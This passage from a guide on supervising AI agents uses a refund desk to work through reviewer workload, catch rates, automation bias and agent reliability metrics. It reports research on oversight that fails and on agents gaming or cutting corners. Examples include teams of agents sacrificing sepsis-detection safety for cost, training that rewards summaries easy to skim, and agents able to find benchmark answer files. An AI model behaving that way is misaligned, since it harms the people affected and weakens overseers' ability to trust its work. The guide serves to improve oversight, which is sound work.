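At six productive hours each, that requires about 4.4 clerks. Six hours may be slightly too many. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In an eight-hour day, 70% is 5.6 hours, which raises the requirement to 4.8 clerks. Neither figure allows for holidays, illness or a Monday with 600 requests, so the retailer probably has to employ six.

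Even a fully staffed desk lets some errors through. The catch rate is the share of the agent's wrong proposals that reviewers stop. For N cases, an error rate e and a catch rate c,

wrong refunds = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose the agent gets 5% of proposals wrong, rather than the 3% in the earlier example, and clerks catch 60% of those. Then 20 proposals a day are wrong, clerks stop 12, and 8 wrong refunds go out. The retailer could halve that number by improving the agent until e is 2.5% or by raising c to 80%. The retailer usually knows N exactly and can estimate e from past cases, but most organisations have never measured c.

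An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the refund desk, that difference would be 38 cases a day, or about two and a half hours of work. This is probably because some agents' errors are easier to identify in advance, so reviewers can concentrate on fewer cases.

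### What happens with three clerks

Three clerks have 18 productive hours a day, enough for 270 careful reviews. If the other 130 requests wait, the backlog reaches 650 by the end of a five-day week. Customers then write to ask where their money is, and answering them takes up more of the clerks' time.

The clerks can also clear the queue by spending 2.7 minutes on each case instead of four. If that lowers the catch rate from 60% to 40%, 12 wrong refunds go out each day instead of eight. Managers are much less likely to notice this than a backlog, because the queue is empty every evening and the customers who received too much don't complain.

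It is more honest to review 270 cases properly and let 130 through unchecked. If the cases are chosen at random, this also produces about 12 wrong refunds (5.4 among the reviewed cases and 6.5 among the others). But if the retailer leaves only refunds under $20 unchecked, errors in those 130 cases cost it at most $130 a day. Those refunds are then in the unattended stage, and the retailer has to clear the agent for that stage instead of pretending that someone approved them.

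### One person and several agents

In the unattended stage, a clerk handles only the cases that agents escalate, so one person might supervise several agents at once. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In Cummings and Mitchell's notation, interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. Then

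fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose the retailer runs several copies of its refund agent. Each works for 20 minutes before escalating a case, which a clerk resolves in four minutes. Each copy then takes four minutes of the clerk's time in every 24, so one clerk could supervise six copies (20 ÷ 4 + 1).

That assumes the copies take turns. In practice two may need help at the same moment, or the clerk may not notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait time (WT):

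fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each escalation waits four minutes on average, the clerk can supervise only 3.5 copies. Cummings and Mitchell tested this in a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. It still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions.

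Even the corrected formula gives an upper limit. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction time measured with one agent is too short for six. Neglect time is also hard to measure. When Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could work alone, the times were longer than in actual use, because users often stepped in before a robot got stuck. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

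Another problem with applying the formula to refunds is that the simple robots in these studies stop when they hit an obstacle, while an agent that has just refunded $83 for a $38 kettle moves on to the next customer. Fan-out can help the retailer estimate how many clerks it needs for escalations, but it leaves out the time needed to look for mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. The retailer therefore has to budget separately for checking a sample of completed refunds.

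### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both known from older automated systems. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. A clerk might miss an earlier refund because the agent didn't mention it, or approve $83 because the agent suggested it, even though the receipt on the same screen shows $38. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

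In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions reduced even very experienced radiologists' accuracy to 45.5%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that 12 of the 40 cases in that experiment came with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists therefore had much more reason to be suspicious than a refund clerk, who sees one wrong proposal in 20.

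*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathology experts, who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice from an AI. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. The experts had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. Time pressure didn't change how often they switched, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

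Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. It builds up with the number of cases, whereas automation bias can affect a clerk's first case of the day. Clearer evidence on the screen may reduce automation bias, but the main remedy for fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals.

The largest measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

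It is hard to tell good reviewers from useless ones by approval rate alone, so a 97% rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If the refund agent is wrong 5% of the time and clerks never reject a correct proposal, clerks who catch every error would approve 95% of proposals, those who catch 60% of errors would approve 97%, and those who catch none would approve 100%.

To test the catch rate directly, Anthropic also had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

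An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check had missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with that check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unlike programmers, refund clerks review cases as their job and not as an interruption to it, so their catch rate is probably higher than 13.6%. But the 60% in the example is an assumption, and more optimistic than the 44% that experts managed in *EduPanel*. At 13.6%, 17 of the 20 wrong refunds would go out each day.

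### Bainbridge's argument from 1983

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. These jobs require attention and practice, and the automation takes away the routine work that provided both. (Training can slow the loss of skill, as the previous section explained.)

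*Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary on a computing blog, quotes Bainbridge on vigilance studies in which even motivated people could watch a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. This limit applies most directly to the unattended stage, where a clerk might watch a feed of completed refunds. It applies less to the approval stage, because the clerk has to open each case and make a decision.

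Better agents make monitoring harder. Suppose an update lowers the refund agent's error rate from 5% to 1%. Each of the five clerks would then see a wrong proposal less than once a day. If their catch rate stayed at 60%, wrong refunds would fall from eight a day to 1.6. If the catch rate dropped to 20% because clerks no longer expected errors, wrong refunds would fall only to 3.2 a day. Customers would still be better off, but the retailer would be wrong to assume that its clerks catch errors as reliably as before.

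### How developers review agents' work

Software developers have more experience supervising agents at work than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

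They rarely watched an agent in real time, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They discussed reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight, and found it difficult because they hadn't written the code. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. A refund clerk who sends a proposal back for a corrected price has the same problem, so the four minutes can become eight.

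To keep up, the developers took four shortcuts, each with a close equivalent at the refund desk.

| Developers' shortcut | Refund desk equivalent | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Read its explanation instead of its tool calls | It never searched for an earlier refund |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Approve when all automatic checks are green | A wrong price that no check covers |
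| Skim for anything odd | Glance at the name and the amount | $83 looks normal for a kettle |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accept the rule it cites for a gift return | It misread the rule |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The retailer can likewise decide openly which refunds get four minutes of review and which get one, so that clerks don't each make up their own rule.

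Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. The interviews show which shortcuts people use but not how many errors those shortcuts miss.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. They say users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's many steps and judge each request as an expert would, all at the same time. Users then rely on quick impressions, and because the agent usually does well, nothing prompts them to think harder.

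They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user signals, including approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The retailer could create a small version of this loop by using last month's approved refunds as examples for the agent, since every $83 that a clerk approved without checking would count as a correct price.

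This is a position paper, which reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two aren't fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues do reply to three alternative views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The evidence they cite for lasting harm is still thin, however, and includes self-reports and one early study of brain activity.
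- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and take attention to read. No interface gives a tired clerk a break.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on people's preferences also works only if those preferences reflect careful judgement.

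Anthropic's experiment suggests a stronger objection, that an automated check may already catch more than people do. But while a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, someone has to compare "$83" with the receipt to see that it's wrong. Software can make that comparison too if it has access to both numbers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. The retailer should therefore have software compare prices and dates, and leave blurred photos and unusual stories to its clerks.

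Several of their other remedies suit a refund desk. Clerks can record their own decision before they see the agent's, take enforced breaks, and alternate between reviewing proposals and deciding cases unaided. Nobody who benefits from approving proposals should review them. Recording a decision first takes longer, so the retailer might require it only for refunds above $100. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so some clerks may resent these measures.

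### Testing whether review is real

The Agent Reliability Profile (Hsu et al.) suggests several ways to check whether reviewers actually examine the cases they approve. The table applies them to the refund desk.

| What to check | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a case to approving it | Many approvals within 20 seconds, or hard cases that take no longer than easy ones | A clerk can leave a case open and do something else |
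| Share of proposals that clerks edit | Almost no edits, although audits keep finding errors | A good agent needs few edits |
| Share that clerks reject | A rate far below the agent's known error rate | Clerks can reject correct proposals to look careful |
| Whether the screen names what will change | A button marked "Approve" without the order and amount | Clerks may not read what it shows |
| Share of planted wrong proposals that clerks stop | A catch rate below the one the retailer planned for | Crude plants are easier to spot than real errors |

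Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers look for more evidence when the stakes rise. The retailer can log how often clerks open the payment receipt before approving a refund above $100.

Only the planted proposals measure the catch rate directly. The retailer can take a closed case, change the price from $38 to $41 and put it in the queue. The payment service has to block the refund even if a clerk approves it. Four planted cases a day add 16 minutes of work daily and produce 80 results in 20 working days. If clerks stop 48 of the 80 planted cases, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 71%.

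That is precise enough for planning but not for judging individual clerks. With five clerks, each sees only 16 planted cases, and a clerk who catches ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The most direct way for the retailer to find out how many cases its clerks can review properly is to group the desk's results by how many cases a clerk had already reviewed that day. If the desk catches 70% of errors in the first 40 cases and 40% after that, clerks should review about 40 and then change tasks.

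Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If the retailer set a minimum of three minutes per case, clerks would soon learn to wait three minutes. The retailer should tell clerks that it plants errors, keep the results out of pay decisions, and respond to a low catch rate first by changing the workload.

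These tests also explain why Hsu and colleagues classify an agent with reflexive approvals as T3 instead of T2. The safeguard at T2 is a person who examines every material action. If clerks approve without looking, the agent in effect acts alone until it asks for help. A retailer that kept the T2 label might rely on a safeguard it doesn't have and plan for eight wrong refunds a day when the true number, at a catch rate of 5%, is 19.

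The refund agent may even be less safe than a normal T3 agent, which is supposed to ask for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard. A developer who expected a clerk to check every refund may not have built in those triggers. In that case, the retailer has to add them or restore real review. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage at specific hazards, for example by making the clerk type in the price from the receipt before the button works.

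### More reviewers, less responsibility

A second reviewer may catch few extra errors, because each reviewer may relax knowing that the other is checking too. If two clerks each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and about three of the 20 wrong refunds would go out. If both catch rates fell to 40%, they would miss 36%, or about seven refunds. The retailer would then have doubled its review time to stop only one more wrong refund a day than a single clerk who catches 60%.

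Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two.

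Teams of agents usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing one agent therefore doesn't show how a team of the same agents will behave.

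Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that teams did worse because each programmer kept to its own part, which made teams less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients and fix the problem. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage shrank from 24 points to four. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

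Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The specification seemed to make agents more cautious, while the lead made them more likely to test the program and fix it.

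The researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a conflict between safety and cost, and they didn't study human teams. Their result is still a warning for a retailer that wants to save review time by having a second agent check the first. If several agents each handle part of a refund, one of them should be explicitly assigned to check the complete refund against the original records.

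The clerks need a similar arrangement. The refund lead should be responsible for the number of wrong refunds across the desk and have the authority to act on it. If one of five clerks is ill, the other four can carefully review only about 360 of the day's 400 requests. The lead must be allowed to leave the remaining 40 until tomorrow and tell the customers, because otherwise the four clerks will rush their reviews.

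## Measuring how reliable the agent is on the organisation's own cases

The calculations of review time and wrong refunds assumed that the agent gets 5% of its proposals wrong. The retailer can replace this assumption with a measurement by testing the agent on its own requests, but an average error rate leaves out much of what it needs to know. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

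Suppose two agents each decide 95% of requests correctly, so a single test run would give them the same score. Agent A is always wrong about gift returns, which make up 5% of requests, and right about everything else. Agent B gets a random 5% wrong, and a different 5% if it handles the same requests again. The retailer can make agent A safe by sending gift returns to a clerk, but with agent B, clerks have to check all 400 requests to find the 20 errors.

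### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability. They derived four dimensions of reliability and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | A failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a case have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | The same cracked kettle earns a refund in one run and a refusal in the next |
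| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or the data changes format | "Came smashed, want my money back" gets a worse decision than a polite letter |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The agent is 95% confident in the $83 refund |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are | The agent refunds another customer's order |

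Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. They also don't test deliberate attacks, so the retailer has to test for prompt injection separately.

Their formula for outcome consistency is short. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

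| Successful runs | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

One of their examples is an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which gives a score of 0.04. The score for a whole test is the average over all tasks. Agent A would score 1.00, and agent B would score 0.81 if it had a 95% chance of success on every request. An agent that always fails also scores 1.00, so consistency is of little value unless the agent is also accurate.

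A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If its true success rate on a request is 50%, its consistency score should be 0, but the average score from five runs is 0.20 because the runs rarely split evenly. With 20 runs, the average is 0.05. The retailer should therefore compare two agents only on the same number of runs.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the proposals it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct proposals higher confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

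An agent can be well calibrated without giving its wrong proposals lower confidence than its correct ones, and vice versa. If it reports 95% confidence in every proposal and is right 95% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the 20 wrong proposals. Another agent might report 70% for every correct proposal and 60% for every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, but the retailer could catch every error by checking the proposals marked 60%.

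Discrimination is the more useful property for deciding which refunds a clerk should check, but a combined measure can obscure it. Rabanser and colleagues summarise predictability with the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The first agent scores 0.95 and the second 0.90, although only the second agent's confidence can locate an error. The retailer should therefore assess the two properties separately, especially when errors are rare.

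### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also completed tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer, follows the company's policy and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

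Each model attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers changed one condition at a time. They reworded each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked for rule violations.

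Over these two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, and combine both sets of tasks. All measures run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Trend in newer models | Range across the 15 agents |
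|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Little improvement | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | Near the maximum for most models | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement, large differences | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Clear improvement | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA | 0.54–0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | Clear improvement | 0.67–0.99 |

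The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85. That could mean one of the five runs ended differently from the other four in nearly a quarter of tasks. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, still scores 0.80, mostly because it fails so regularly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which gives the retailer a reason to include a cheaper model in its own test.

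On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Although discrimination had improved, setting aside most models' least confident answers still raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The retailer should therefore test the agent's confidence on its own cases before letting the agent decide which refunds need a clerk.

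The good results for faults need some caution. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, and each retry has a fair chance of working. By that code, only about 2% of calls still fail after all the retries (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests.

Rabanser and colleagues list several other limitations. They used only two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Setting randomness to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. With 26 airline tasks, each task makes up almost 4% of a model's score.

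On 25 November 2026 the tracker listed the same 15 models as the paper. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. It also explains a correction to the consistency formula. An earlier version gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. Anyone who copied the formula from the first preprint will need the corrected version.

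Separate measures of reliability are still needed as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need them, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. Even at 99% accuracy, the refund agent would make four errors a day, and it would still matter whether the retailer could identify them.

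### Do errors compound over many steps?

A refund takes several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the usual calculation. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(all steps succeed) = pⁿ

With p at 0.95, the result is about 0.36 for 20 steps and 0.74 for six. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that, by the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

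The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Alenezi treats the result as an upper limit because real errors are often correlated. The result isn't always an upper limit, because errors that cluster in the same cases, like the wrong data fields described earlier, leave more of the other cases correct. But an error can also make the next one more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

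Success rates on longer tasks can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers ten models and 23,392 attempts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with a predicted 33.0%. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, compared with a predicted rate of roughly 34%.

One reason an agent can do better than the formula predicts is that it can correct its own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in one set of tasks and 32.8% in the other, typically within two or three steps. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they corrected some and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none.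 These models were from 2025 or early 2026. Weaker models can recover far less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a simple model of why recovering from errors matters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting the error, about 60% survive. The probabilities are invented, but the model shows that noticing errors can help as much as avoiding them.

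Agents often have enough information to notice an error. In the same study, a language model annotated 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the problem and recovered, so it doesn't measure how often agents overlook such evidence in general.

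Splitting up the work can also keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on dividing a task into the smallest possible parts, so that an agent can concentrate on one step at a time. Even with 99.999% accuracy per step, the formula would give a million-step task about a one in 22,000 chance of finishing without an error.

An agent handling a refund can no longer correct an error by itself once it has paid. If it finds the wrong order, it may notice that the address doesn't match, but only if it checks before paying. The retailer should therefore measure how often whole cases end correctly rather than multiply the success rates of single steps. The record of each step is still useful for finding where errors begin.

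### Succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while the similarly named pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits τ-bench with introducing pass^k. Citing τ-bench, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports that agents with 60% success in single runs may reach only 25% over repeated trials.

Pass^5 and pass@5 rank agents A and B in opposite order. Agent A scores 95% on both, because it is always right about the same requests. Agent B scores 77% (0.95⁵) on pass^5 but almost 100% on pass@5, because it is nearly certain to get each request right at least once in five attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep the one that works, but not the refund desk, which pays on the first answer.

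Pass^k is also relevant to fraud, because a customer can repeat a refused request until the agent approves it. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived 45 days ago, and the agent correctly refuses 90% of the time. If the customer sends the same request five times, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of refusing every time, so the customer has a 41% chance of getting the refund. The retailer can prevent this with a software rule that sends repeated requests for the same order to a clerk.

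To estimate pass^k, the retailer runs each case more than k times and calculates the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If the agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, 21 of the 56 possible sets of five contain only successes, so pass^5 for that case is 0.375. The retailer then averages the results over all cases. Raising agent A's average success rate to the fifth power would give the wrong figure, 77%.

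### How many cases are enough?

If the agent decides 300 randomly chosen requests and gets 15 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 8%. For the whole desk, that is between 12 and 32 wrong proposals a day, which is precise enough to plan how many clerks the retailer needs.

Some errors are so serious that the retailer wants to see none at all, such as a refund to the wrong customer. But a test without any such error doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test satisfies

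(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, f is just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation. If a serious error does occur, the retailer needs a larger test to support the same claim.

| Serious errors in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 474 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

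The retailer has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 300 cases, sees one serious error and then extends the test to 474. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1% would pass under that rule about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. If developers fix the error instead, they have changed the agent, so the count starts again from zero.

The cases must also be independent. Running 60 requests five times each does not give 300 independent cases, because an agent that mishandles gift returns will mishandle the same ones each time. As in the data audit, the requests should come from many days.

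### Errors too rare to test for

At 400 requests a day, a rate below 1% still allows almost four serious errors daily. The retailer handles about 100,000 requests in 250 working days. To show that serious errors happen less than once a year, it would need about 300,000 cases without one, or three years of requests, and it would have replaced the model several times in that period.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. For an accident that happens once in 100 million miles, the shortcut above requires 300 million miles without one. The researchers concluded that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone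 couldn't provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

Refund errors do less harm than car crashes, and the retailer can replay requests much faster than anyone can drive. But it has a limited number of real requests, and old ones can't include a new kind of fraud.

Testing the dangerous situations directly is more efficient. Suppose one request in 200 concerns an item that the retailer has already refunded. The retailer creates 300 varied cases of this kind in its test environment, and the agent never pays twice. Its failure rate in this situation is then below about 1%, so the rate of double payments across all requests is below about one in 20,000, or one every 50 working days. Showing the same with ordinary requests would take about 60,000 of them without a double payment. Direct testing only works for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the invented cases are as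 difficult as real ones.

For everything else, the retailer has to limit the damage from errors instead of trying to prove they won't happen. The $200 cap, for instance, also applies to errors nobody predicted.

### Past cases, repeated runs and a shadow run

In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for agents in general, or on which tasks and conditions they will face. The retailer can settle most of this for a single refund desk, because the desk's operating boundary defines the conditions and last year's requests show what customers ask for. The retailer still has to write down what counts as an error and which errors are serious. It can then test the agent in three steps.

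The retailer draws 300 closed requests at random from the past year, leaving out any it used to write the procedure or adjust the agent. It adds perhaps 50 difficult requests and scores them separately so that they don't distort the estimated error rate.

Two employees agree on the correct decision for each case, because the original decision may be wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, the researchers excluded 24 tasks with problems such as incorrect answer keys, answers that contradicted the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Accuracy was significantly higher without these tasks, so the errors had made agents look worse than they were.

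The agent also must not be able to see the answer. The tracker describes how agents could find the GAIA solutions in a file in their own folder and in copies on the internet. At the refund desk, the order record of a closed case may already show that a clerk paid the refund. The retailer has to restore each record to its state when the request arrived, or the agent may copy the clerk's decision.

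**Repeated runs.** The retailer picks 60 of the 300 cases and runs each one five times unchanged, five times with different wording and five times with faults such as a timeout or a missing delivery date. That makes 900 runs, so software has to score them against the agreed decisions. The retailer then looks at the four dimensions separately:

- For consistency, it lists every case in which the five unchanged runs ended differently.
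- For robustness, it divides the accuracy under each changed condition by the accuracy in the unchanged runs.
- For predictability, it checks how many of the errors are among the 10% of proposals with the lowest confidence. Random sorting would put about 10% of the errors there.
- For safety, it counts serious errors and adds up the money that would have gone to the wrong people.

Some of this testing works without knowing the correct decision. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, offers one such measure and compares the tools, their order and their inputs across 1,140 runs by six models. The retailer could use such a comparison to find unclear cases among thousands of old requests. The comparison would miss the $83 refund if the agent proposed $83 every time.

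In a **shadow run**, the agent now works on live requests, while the retailer records its output without using it. Clerks decide every case as before and don't see the agent's proposals, because these could influence them. The agent can read live data, but its payment and email tools only record what it tries to do.

In ten working days, the agent handles 4,000 requests. Suppose it disagrees with the clerks on 300. A senior colleague reviews these 300 cases without knowing which decision came from the agent. At four minutes each, this takes 20 hours. The colleague also reviews 200 random cases in which the agent and the clerks agreed. If two of those decisions are wrong, the agent and the clerks probably shared about 37 errors across the 3,700 agreed cases, and comparing their decisions would have missed all of them.

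The shadow run uses current requests, prices and data faults, which past cases can't provide. But the agent can't talk to customers during the run, so a case stops when it needs to ask a question, such as which of two kettles broke. The retailer can judge whether the question was a good one and test the rest of the conversation with simulated customers, as τ-bench does. Ten days also can't cover the returns after Christmas, so the retailer should repeat the run in a busy period before relying on the results for such periods.

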